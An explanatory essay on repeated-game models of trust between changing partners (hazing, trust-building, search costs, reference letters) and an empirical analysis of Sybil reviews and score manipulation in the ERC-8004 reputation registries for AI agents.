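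An agent that follows the sequence D, C1, C2, C2 and so on eventually earns 8 a round. An agent that always cheats in round two gets 4 and then 11 from each partner, an average of 7.5. If it waits until round three, it averages (4 + 5 + 14)/3, or about 7.67. Waiting longer brings the average closer to 8 but never up to it, so a patient agent doesn't cheat.

The shorter sequence D, C2, C2 and so on fails. An agent that always cheats in round two gets 4 and then 14, averaging 9 per round. Starting with C1 is worse, since an agent could take 11 from a new partner every round.

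The same comparison gives a general condition. Let P be the payoff per round that the sequence settles at, pᵢ the planned payoff in round i, and c the most an agent can get by cheating in round k. A serial defector that cheats in round k of every partnership collects p₁ + … + pₖ₋₁ + c over k rounds, while an agent that has reached the cooperative stage collects kP. Patient agents stay honest if the first total is smaller, which rearranges to

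(P − p₁) + … + (P − pₖ₋₁) > c − P.

The left side is the payoff the agent has given up so far with this partner and would have to give up again with the next. The right side is the gain from cheating now, relative to P. The two sides can't be equal, because even a slightly impatient agent would then prefer to cheat, since that payoff comes sooner.

| Round | Planned action | Given up so far | Gain from cheating now |
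|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | 0 | −8 |
| 2 | C1 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 and later | C2 | 7 | 6 |

Without the C1 round, an agent would have given up only 4 when it first had the chance to gain 6.

Berker and Conitzer call the final payoff, 8 in this case, the goal value and the low-payoff rounds before it the hazing period. They prove that every optimal sequence has this form, and that if agents are patient enough, the goal value is the highest payoff two agents can get by playing the same action. Agents accept the hazing because they expect the goal value later. Once they reach it, they stay honest because cheating would mean another hazing period.

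Hazing requires more patience from agents than retaliation between fixed partners does. An agent that cheats in this game gains 6, then loses 4 in the next round and 3 in the round after, so honesty requires 6 ≤ 4δ + 3δ², or δ of at least about 0.90. If partners couldn't leave each other, a δ of 0.6 would be enough. Less patient agents need longer hazing, because the threshold falls to 0.82 if agents play D twice before C2 and approaches 0.6 as the hazing gets longer.

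In the standard game, patient agents need to start a new partnership with two rounds of mutual defection. These same rounds deterred cheats from returning under new names, but now an established agent must also go through them each time it changes partners.

### Finding the cheapest hazing

Hazing that lasts longer than necessary wastes payoff. In the three-action game, the total loss must exceed 6 and all payoffs are whole numbers, so the sequence that loses 7 has the smallest possible loss. With more actions, the best combination is harder to find. Suppose one hazing action loses 4, another loses 7, and the total must exceed 9. No combination adds up to 10, so the best choice is one of each, for a total of 11.

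Berker and Conitzer prove that finding the minimum hazing is weakly NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method solves every case quickly when the payoffs can be very large numbers. They build games in which every hazing action is safe to play at any time. Finding the minimum hazing in these games also solves the known hard problem of deciding whether given whole numbers, each used any number of times, can add up exactly to a target.

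They also give three algorithms:

- A dynamic program works out the cheapest way to finish from each possible amount of hazing so far. It doesn't need to know how the agents reached that amount, because only the amount affects which actions are safe next. Its running time grows with the number of actions multiplied by the gain from cheating.
- An integer program chooses only how often to use each action. This is enough because agents can group identical actions together, and play the least tempting ones first, without raising the total cost. In random games with 30 actions, it overtook the dynamic program once the largest payoff from cheating reached about 1,500.
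- An approximation algorithm finds a sequence within any chosen percentage of the minimum, and stays fast even when payoffs are huge.

The best hazing sometimes gets harsher from one round to the next. In one of Berker and Conitzer's examples, the agents must give up more than 10 points in total. One action loses them 5 points and is safe immediately, while another loses them 6 and is safe only after more than 4 points of hazing. They lose the least by taking the first action and then the second, for a total of 11. If the hazing could never get harsher, they would have to take the first action three times and give up 15.

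Real markets probably offer few enough actions for a computer to solve the problem easily. Getting agents from different developers to follow the same sequence may be harder, but a platform could calculate one and publish it.

### Partners with different roles

Berker and Conitzer assume that both partners always take the same action, but buyers and suppliers do different things. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) allows partners to have different actions and payoffs. Even partners with identical payoffs can gain from acting differently. In one of the paper's games, two agents that both cooperate get 8 each per round. If they take turns defecting instead, each alternates between 17 and 0, averaging 8.5.

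The hazing with the smallest total loss of payoff can be unfair. In another example, both partners eventually earn 99 a round. The hazing that loses the least takes a single round, in which one partner earns 5 and the other 50, so one gives up 94 and the other 49. Treating both equally would mean that both earn nothing, which is a larger total loss.

An agent may also want to leave a partner without having cheated. If one side of a partnership benefits greatly in the first round and the other benefits later, the first side can take its gains and leave. For example, a purchasing agent could use a supplier's new-customer discount, then move on to the next supplier with a similar offer. Fleischmann and colleagues therefore require that neither partner would gain by leaving after any round, even if both have followed the plan.

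Patient agents can reach a given long-run arrangement if the game has a suitable hazing action for each player. While both agents play these actions, the most either can get, even by deviating, must be less than its average payoff later. In the standard game, mutual defection meets this requirement for any arrangement that gives each agent more than 1.

The freedom to leave therefore doesn't rule out exploitation. In the earlier deal, the supplier ships only 60% of the orders and the buyer averages 1.2. Suppose every supplier requires six rounds of mutual defection first, then repeatedly leaves two prepaid orders unshipped and ships the next three. A patient buyer stays, because if it left, it would go through another six rounds of mutual defection and end up with the same deal. Leaving helps it only if some supplier offers better terms.

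Finding the hazing that sacrifices the least payoff is still NP-hard in these games. Fleischmann and colleagues' algorithm works when the long-run arrangement maximises the partners' combined payoff, and its running time again depends on the size of the payoffs.

### Building trust gradually

Economists studied costly starts well before this work on computing them. In Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's model, agents sometimes lose honest partners because a partner leaves the market. If each agent stays for another round with probability δ, a partnership continues with probability δ². At δ = 0.9 it lasts about 5.3 rounds on average, and agents spend about a third of their time in hazing, which Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara call trust-building. Their formulas give these results for the standard game:

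| δ | Shortest trust-building period | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 rounds | 1.18 |
| 0.8 | 2 rounds | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 2 rounds | 1.66 |
| 0.99 | 2 rounds | 1.96 |

Agents can reduce this loss by starting with small orders instead of not trading at first. Suppose the gains from trading and from cheating are both proportional to the size of the order, honest partnerships last, and δ is 0.9. The first order can then be 44% of full size, followed by 69%, 83%, 90% and so on. Each order is just small enough that stealing the payment isn't worth having to start again. An agent loses 1.11 in total by starting with small orders, compared with 1.90 for two rounds without trade. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) analyses partners who start small before a larger project, and connects this choice with risk and the cost of searching for a partner.

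New partners may be tempted to skip the initial period in which both accept lower payoffs, which Kranton (1996), in *The Formation of Cooperative Relationships*, describes as a "bond". If everyone else still requires this period, two new partners can agree to cooperate at once, and neither will cheat because it would have to accept lower payoffs at first with its next partner. But if every pair reasons this way, no one requires the initial period, and an agent can cheat and change partners without losing anything.

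Kranton finds that the temptation to skip the small orders disappears if agents are uncertain enough about how much a new partner values the future. An agent that proposes skipping them may be planning to steal a large order and leave. Language-model agents can easily propose this shortcut in a message, and an agent trained to be accommodating may be more likely to accept it.

Agents don't all need to wait equally long. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara show that a mixture of shorter and longer trust-building periods can be stable and can do better than any single length. In the standard game at δ = 0.99, waiting one round isn't quite enough if everyone does it, but about 98% of the agents looking for partners can wait one round if the rest wait two. The agents that wait two rounds defect in round two against those that wait one, and then leave them. The risk of meeting such an agent makes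 a good partner worth keeping, and the average payoff rises from 1.96 to 1.98.

### Why leaving can help

In the models with hazing, even agents that never cheat get lower payoffs at the start of a relationship. If some agents always defect, starting over can lower payoffs without any hazing. Ghosh and Ray (1995), in *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows*, study communities in which some members are myopic, caring only about the present. New partners test each other and cooperate if the test succeeds. According to Ghosh and Ray, the myopic members make cooperation possible by making new relationships harder to start.

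Rob and Yang (2005), in *Long-Term Relationships as Safeguards*, model a population in which some agents always defect, some always cooperate and others maximise their payoffs. They find that being able to choose whether to stay with a partner makes cooperation easier, even when no information passes between partnerships.

For example, suppose that in the standard game δ is 0.99, some agents always defect and move on, and the rest cooperate from the start and leave any partner that defects.

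1. An agent that cheats a new partner gains 1. If the partner was honest, it also loses the chance of a lasting partnership.
2. It must then search again. Each defector it meets while trying to cooperate costs it 2, because it gets 0 instead of 2.
3. Honesty pays if at least about 52% of the agents looking for partners are defectors.
4. Honest agents settle down with each other, while defectors are always looking for someone new. Defectors can therefore make up 52% of those looking even if they are only about 4% of all agents.

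In Sugaya and Wolitzky's anonymous market, a few agents that always defected could make cooperation almost impossible. Here, agents can stay with an honest partner, and defectors help sustain cooperation by making honest partners harder to replace. Cooperation can break down if there are too few defectors. If they fell below 4% in this example, another honest partner would be so easy to find that agents would cheat and leave, unless the market introduced hazing. This may help explain why Ghosh and Ray find that increasing the number of patient agents affects cooperation very differently from making the same agents more patient.

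Researchers have also used simulations to study strategies that cooperate first and leave after a defection. Rudolf Schuessler studied the threat of exit in 1989, as did Viktor Vanberg and Roger Congleton in 1992, and Athena Aktipis studied a strategy called "walk away" in 2004. Fleischmann and colleagues cite two 2024 studies by Chin-wing Leung and others in which most agents learned a similar rule on their own. Under this rule, called "Out-for-Tat", an agent leaves a partner that defects against it.

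### Search costs and the supply of partners

A search cost discourages cheats from moving on in the same way as hazing does. In the standard game with δ = 0.9, a cheat that loses F finding its next partner and then goes through T rounds of mutual defection loses δF + δ + … + δᵀ in total. This total must be at least 1 to deter the cheat.

| Cost of finding a partner | Rounds of hazing needed |
|---|---|
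| 0 | 2 |
| 0.11 | 1 |
| 1.11 | 0 |

A high search cost can also trap a victim with a bad partner. An agent whose partner always defects can earn 1 a round by defecting too, worth 10 in total, while a lasting honest partnership is worth 20. It therefore leaves if finding an honest partner costs less than 10. A search cost between 1.11 and 10 deters cheats and still lets victims leave. This range shrinks as the gain from a single theft grows, and disappears when that gain reaches 9.

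Software agents can probably search for partners with very little effort, since one can contact hundreds of suppliers in a few minutes. This helps a buyer whose supplier has cheated it, but it also means a dishonest supplier loses much less by moving on. Platforms that make it easier to find partners may therefore need longer hazing or better records.

The supply of partners matters in a similar way. Suppose suppliers outnumber buyers, so a supplier looking for a customer sometimes goes a round without trade and gets a payoff of 1. At δ = 0.9, no hazing is necessary if the chance of finding no customer is at least 56% in each round of searching. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara compare this to theories of unemployment in which workers put in effort because they may not find another job if they lose theirs.

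A scarcity of partners deters cheating only on the side that has trouble finding them. Buyers in this market could cheat a supplier and replace it at once, so something else would have to deter them. If partners are plentiful on both sides, a single willing replacement is enough to make cheating worthwhile. An agent can cheat its first partner, gain 1, and cooperate with its second from then on.

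### References from earlier partners

A portable record makes it harder for a cheat to start afresh with new partners. Suppose a defection has some chance of becoming known to all later partners, who then exclude the agent permanently, leaving it with a payoff of 1 per round. At δ = 0.9, hazing can be shortened from two rounds to one if that chance is about 1.2%, and is unnecessary if it is about 11%. This assumes that every later partner reads the record. If only some do, at least 56% must recognise a cheat, as before.

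Even a record with very little information can help new partners cooperate sooner. In *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters* (Fujiwara-Greve, Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzuki, 2008), partners can write each other letters, and they do so only in rounds when both have cooperated. A new partner can see whether an agent has a letter, but not what happened in the earlier partnership. Two agents with letters cooperate immediately, while any other pair goes through the usual trust-building period.

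Agents don't write letters during trust-building, because if they did, a cheat could defect for one round as planned, collect a letter, leave, and exploit its next partner. A letter is valid for only one round, so an agent can't keep using an old one after it starts cheating.

The average payoffs below come from applying the model to the standard game at δ = 0.9, with two rounds of trust-building where agents need it.

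| What agents have when they look for a partner | New pairs that skip trust-building | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No letters | none | 1.66 |
| Letters from their last partner, none for newcomers | about 11% | 1.69 |
| Letters from their last partner, and one for each newcomer | all, unless somebody has cheated | 2.00 |

Reference letters raise payoffs only slightly when newcomers don't have them, because both partners need a letter to skip the trust-building period and only about a third of the agents looking for partners have one. Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues prove that the best payoff is always higher with letters than with trust-building alone, and point out that giving newcomers letters would raise it further. But giving newcomers letters works only if a cheat can't get another one by returning under a new name.

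Partners also need a reason to write letters. In the 2008 model, writing one doesn't affect the writer's payoff. A version published in 2012 shows that partners may write them voluntarily even when they give up some payoff to do so. An operator with several names could write letters for itself, so a platform should accept them only from a different verified principal.

Berker and Conitzer suggest studying agents that can choose to reveal their history, for instance to show that they behaved well and that their last partner cheated them. This would help an honest agent, which loses its partner and, in the letter system, its chance of a letter when it leaves a cheat. If a record from a source other than the agent, such as the platform, showed that it had cooperated while its partner defected, its next partner could trust it at once.

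## Reputation registries for agents in public use

The ERC-8004 standard already lets AI agents carry a record from one partner to the next by keeping their reviews on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. According to Singh (2026), authors from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and on two others, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and review on these three chains up to 13 May 2026, about 173,000 registrations and 155,000 reviews.

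### From registration to first review

The standard has an identity registry, a reputation registry for reviews, and a validation registry for independent checks of an agent's work, such as rerunning a job. Xiong and colleagues found no validation registry operating on the three chains, so for now buyers have only the reviews.

Suppose a supplier registers an agent on Base.

1. The supplier sends a request to the identity registry, which gives the agent the next free number and issues a token for it. Whoever holds the token owns the agent. The supplier pays a transaction fee but leaves no deposit and doesn't have to prove who it is.
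2. The supplier links the number to a registration file, which describes the agent and lists the addresses where other programs can reach it. It can also do this later, or never.
3. A purchasing agent finds the file, places an order and pays.
4. The purchasing agent posts a review. This consists of a number, up to two tags that say what the number measures, and an optional link to a file with comments and proof of payment.
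5. The next buyer asks the registry for a summary. It chooses which reviewers and tags to count, and the registry returns the average.

A real review can contain little more than a score and a comment. On 30 January, the day after the launch, someone gave agent 14645 on Ethereum a score of 80. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) reproduces the comment: "The way they've standardized agent interactions is going to change the industry." The review has no tags and mentions no task or payment.

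Anyone can review an agent except its owner and the accounts the owner has authorised to manage it. Reviewers don't need to have dealt with the agent. They can revoke their own reviews, which removes them from the summary but leaves them readable, so a buyer can still see that a reviewer has changed their mind. Anyone can also respond to a review, for example to show that the reviewer got a refund, but nobody rules on disputes.

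Earlier drafts had stricter rules. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required the supplier's agent to authorise a buyer's review when it accepted the task, and made the authorisation public. A later draft from Ethereum turned the authorisation into a signature and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The registries now in use have neither rule.

Authorisation had some advantages. A buyer could refuse to pay until it received an authorisation, and later buyers could spot missing reviews by comparing the number of authorisations with the number of reviews. The present rule makes it easier for victims to complain, because they don't need the supplier's permission, but it also allows complaints from people who never bought anything.

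The reviews are attached to the agent's number, so whoever buys the agent's token gets them too. When the token is transferred, the registry clears the agent's payment account but keeps the reviews.

### What the registries contain

The table gives the main results from Xiong and colleagues.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
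| No link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Agents with a review | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviewed agents with no other reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registrations are placeholders. The paper's abstract describes the 3%, 4% and 15% as agents with a "live" service, but the researchers checked only that the file listed a service, not that it responded. The share of working agents could therefore be lower. It could also be somewhat higher, because they counted a file as valid only if one field matched the standard's wording exactly, which would exclude working agents whose wording differed slightly.

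The number of registrations is also a poor measure of the number of suppliers. The same description of an AI trading agent appears on 49,187 agents, almost all on BNB Smart Chain. On Ethereum, 1% of owner accounts hold 58.5% of the agents. Some of this concentration is harmless, since platforms register agents for their users. An account associated with one such platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different accounts.

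On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 reviewed agents (41%) have no link to a registration file, so a buyer couldn't have learned from the registry what these agents do or how to reach them.

*The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) also found most identities on BNB Smart Chain and most reviews on Base. On BNB Smart Chain, however, it counted 238,206 identities, more than twice as many as Xiong and colleagues, and 11,705 reviews, less than half as many. A later count would explain the extra identities but not the missing reviews, because nobody can delete entries from the ledger. The totals therefore depend on how researchers collect and count the entries, even though the record is public.

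The three chains may not be typical either. *The Web4 Agent Economy* found that 88% of registered identities on Celo, a smaller chain, list a service that other AI programs can call, compared with 1.5% on BNB Smart Chain.

### What a score means

The standard deliberately leaves the meaning of a score to the reviewer. A score can be a rating, a response time in milliseconds or an amount of revenue in dollars. Suppose three customers give a supplier 5 out of 5, and a fourth reviewer enters its revenue of $1,600. The supplier's average is then about 404, well above that of a rival whose only review is 40 out of 100. Without the revenue entry, the supplier's average would be 5, and the rival would rank higher.

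Counting only reviews with the same tag helps with the revenue entry but not with the two rating scales. On Ethereum, the scores tagged "review" have a median of 4, yet a quarter of them are 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers rate out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, all 2,946 scores tagged "trade" are zero, and a buyer can't tell whether the trades failed or the zeros mean something else.

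Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with reviews on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and their scores on the two chains had almost no correlation. Inconsistent scales could produce this result even if the agents behaved the same on both chains. Whatever the reason, a buyer on one chain can't use the average score from another to recognise a cheat.

Averages are also easy to manipulate, because the registry accepts almost any number as a score. The agent with the most reviews has 1,552 of them, averaging 99.9, and a single review of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

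Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 would slow manipulation but add little to its cost. On Base, the cheapest of the three chains, the median fee for a review is 0.27 cents.

- An honest supplier has 100 reviews that average 95. A rival posts six zeros, which bring the average down to 89.6. This costs the rival 1.6 cents.
- A dishonest supplier has 20 reviews that average 80. It posts 20 perfect scores from other accounts and reaches 90, for 5.4 cents.

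The median would be more robust than the average, because a few extreme scores barely move it. But an attacker can still control the median by posting about as many reviews as the honest customers did. For the supplier with 100 reviews, that would cost about 27 cents.

Xiong and colleagues compare these costs with what agents earn. Among agents on Base whose payments they could trace, the median total received was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. The median is 259 times the cost of one false review. These small totals suggest that many agents have had little business to lose so far, although the researchers could not trace payments into shared accounts or through escrow, where a third party holds the money until the job is done.

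### How the researchers identified Sybils

Every new account needs some of the chain's own currency to pay transaction fees. Xiong and colleagues identified the account that first sent currency to each reviewer, then the account that first funded that sender, and so on. They grouped reviewers whose money led back to the same source and flagged them as Sybils, meaning that one party probably controlled them.

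This test can flag honest reviewers. Many people get their first currency from an exchange, and an exchange can pay thousands of unrelated customers from one account. The researchers excluded funders that are smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain, but do not describe excluding exchanges. A company that funds ten purchasing agents from one account would also look like a Sybil group, even if each agent had used the supplier it reviewed. Conversely, an operator could avoid the test by funding its accounts from several exchanges.

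The true share of Sybil reviewers could therefore be well above or below the reported figures. But some of the groups behave in ways that are hard to reconcile with independent customers:

- On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with one funder wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, about three quarters of all reviews on that chain. They wrote 6,295 of them within 24 hours, and 73% of their scores were exactly 70.
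- On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 did nothing afterwards. The researchers traced this operator separately, since the main test leaves out funding by smart contracts.

Coordinated reviews can lower an agent's score as well as raise it. For agents that also had other reviews, Xiong and colleagues recalculated scores without the flagged ones. The flagged reviews had raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 on Base. The low ratings might come from rivals, or from monitoring services that use several accounts to test agents automatically. Differences of a few points are also hard to interpret because the reviews use a mixture of scales.

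A cited payment doesn't show that a review is genuine. On each chain, at least 98.7% of reviews have no proof of payment and don't identify a task. On Base, 770 reviews include a claimed proof of payment, and the funding test flagged 713 of them. Xiong and colleagues conclude that such claims mean little because nobody checks them. Yet they also report that 668 reviews on Base cite payments that did reach the escrow account of one marketplace, the Agent Commerce Protocol, so at least 600 of the flagged reviews must cite a real payment. Either some operators were paying their own agents to make the reviews look genuine, or the test flagged many real customers.

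If the flags are right, a buyer on Base has usable reviews for only 3,770 of the 50,985 registered agents. Even if about half the flags are wrong, the buyer can't tell which ones, so it still doesn't know which reviews to trust. The study doesn't show whether anyone has lost money by relying on these scores.

### Whether agents rate each other

Community enforcement among AI agents would require agents to report on one another. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David looked for such reports on Ethereum between 29 January and 9 June 2026. This is a post on the Ethereum Research forum, and its tables give slightly different totals for the number of agents, so its figures warrant some caution.

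About 95% of the 34,338 agents had no reviewer, which matches the data from Xiong and colleagues for the same chain. Another 4.3% had one, and only 35 agents had more than four. Registered agents rarely reviewed each other, and most reviews came from ordinary accounts.

OB-David asks whether people, rather than agents, still drive the system. The data don't really show this, because an ordinary account can belong to a person or a program. Ethereum's specification recommends that agents post reviews from the account listed in their registration, but an agent that uses another account looks like an outsider. Given how regular many of the reviews are, programs probably wrote a lot of them.

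Readers on the forum suggested that agents may judge each other privately and leave few traces on the blockchain. OB-David agreed that this was possible, and added that Ethereum's high fees discourage reviews. Base does have many more reviews, as OB-David noted, but more than 90% of them come from flagged accounts.

The missing reviews create the newcomer problem on a large scale for purchasing agents. Refusing suppliers without reviews rules out 95% of the agents on Ethereum, including honest ones, but accepting them leaves a purchasing agent with no protection against whitewashing.

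### What eBay's record was worth

Reputation has worked better on eBay. In a field experiment that Paul Resnick and colleagues published in 2006, an established vintage postcard dealer offered matching lots under the usual, well-reviewed name and under new names with little history. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more under the established name. In a smaller experiment with fairly new sellers, one or two negative reviews made no detectable difference to what buyers would pay.

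The premium gives a rough idea of how much theft a good reputation can deter. Suppose a seller keeps a payment, ships nothing, and then has to start again under a new name. If it loses 8.1% on each later sale of the same size, its losses will match what it stole after about 12 sales. A seller that needs hundreds of sales to rebuild its reputation would therefore stay honest, but one that needs only five would not if the premium were all it stood to lose.

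Retaliation between buyers and sellers was a problem on eBay too. In 2013, Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels found from eBay data and laboratory experiments that both retaliation and the exchange of favours distorted ratings. In the laboratory, ratings became more accurate and trade more efficient when neither side could see the other's rating before giving its own, or when buyers could leave a kind of rating that sellers couldn't give in return. In 2008, eBay had stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings.

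Reviews under ERC-8004 are public immediately, so a supplier that gets a bad one can use as many accounts as it likes to retaliate against any purchasing agent that is also registered. This gives purchasing agents a reason not to register, since an unregistered agent has no record to attack.

The most important difference between eBay and an open registry is that eBay accepts feedback only from the buyer and seller in a sale on its site. The company can see whether the sale took place and can suspend accounts. Evidence that eBay's ratings are worth money therefore doesn't show that an open registry's ratings are worth money too.

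### What exclusion would require

Refusing an agent because of its record makes sense only if the record reflects how the agent treated its partners. Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to the standard, three of which matter most for exclusion.

The registry should accept only reviews that cite a payment to the agent, and it should check each payment itself. This would make false reviews much more expensive. If a marketplace charges 2% on each sale, an operator that pays its own agent $100 ten times would spend $20 in fees to get ten reviews. Ten reviews on Base now cost under 3 cents. However, $20 would still be a small expense for an operator that planned to steal thousands of dollars.

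Linking payments to agents is hard. A participant in *ERC-8004*, the standard's public discussion, points out that a financial custodian often signs a company's payments, so they don't appear to come from the company's agent. If the company changes custodians, its payment history stays with the old one. Escrow causes a similar problem. In the data from Xiong and colleagues, none of the accounts that received money through the Agent Commerce Protocol had been listed in the registry by an agent.

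Proof of payment also doesn't prove delivery, since a seller that takes the money and delivers nothing leaves the same proof as an honest one. Escrow could provide better evidence. Under the Agent Commerce Protocol, the buyer deposits the money, the supplier does the work, and an evaluator may check it. The software then pays the supplier, or refunds the buyer if the job fails or runs out of time. A registry could count completed and refunded jobs for each agent without relying on reviews. It would still need a way to tell whether a buyer rejected bad work or good work.

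To make scores comparable, Xiong and colleagues propose a public list that fixes the unit and range for each tag, with the registry rejecting scores outside the range. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* suggests a simpler convention in which one star equals 20 points and five stars equal 100, but this helps only if all reviewers follow it. For excluding defectors, a yes or no would probably be more useful than either, because later partners need to know whether the supplier delivered what the buyer had paid for, and they can't learn that from a score of 73.

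New names have to cost something for reviewers as well as suppliers, or an operator can register more of both. The researchers suggest requiring deposits that reviewers forfeit if they lose a dispute, and limiting each principal's total influence. They would identify principals by who funded the accounts or by a verified identity. Limits based on funding would bring back the problem with exchanges, because thousands of unrelated customers could end up sharing one reviewer's influence. Verified identities avoid this, but someone has to verify them, and the standard's designers wanted a system that anyone could join without permission.

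Someone has to decide disputes over deposits and false complaints. At present, an honest supplier that receives six scores of zero from a rival can only attach a response and hope that buyers read it. Until there is an independent judge, any competitor can spend a few cents to remove a supplier from consideration by purchasing agents that automatically exclude those with a low average score.

Buyers can already protect themselves somewhat by choosing whose reviews to count. If a company counted only reviews from its own agents and from partners it has dealt with for years, an attacker's accounts would have no effect unless one of those partners was dishonest or hacked. But with so few genuine reviews, almost no supplier would have one from these sources. The company's agent would have to treat nearly every supplier as a newcomer and begin with escrow or a small order.
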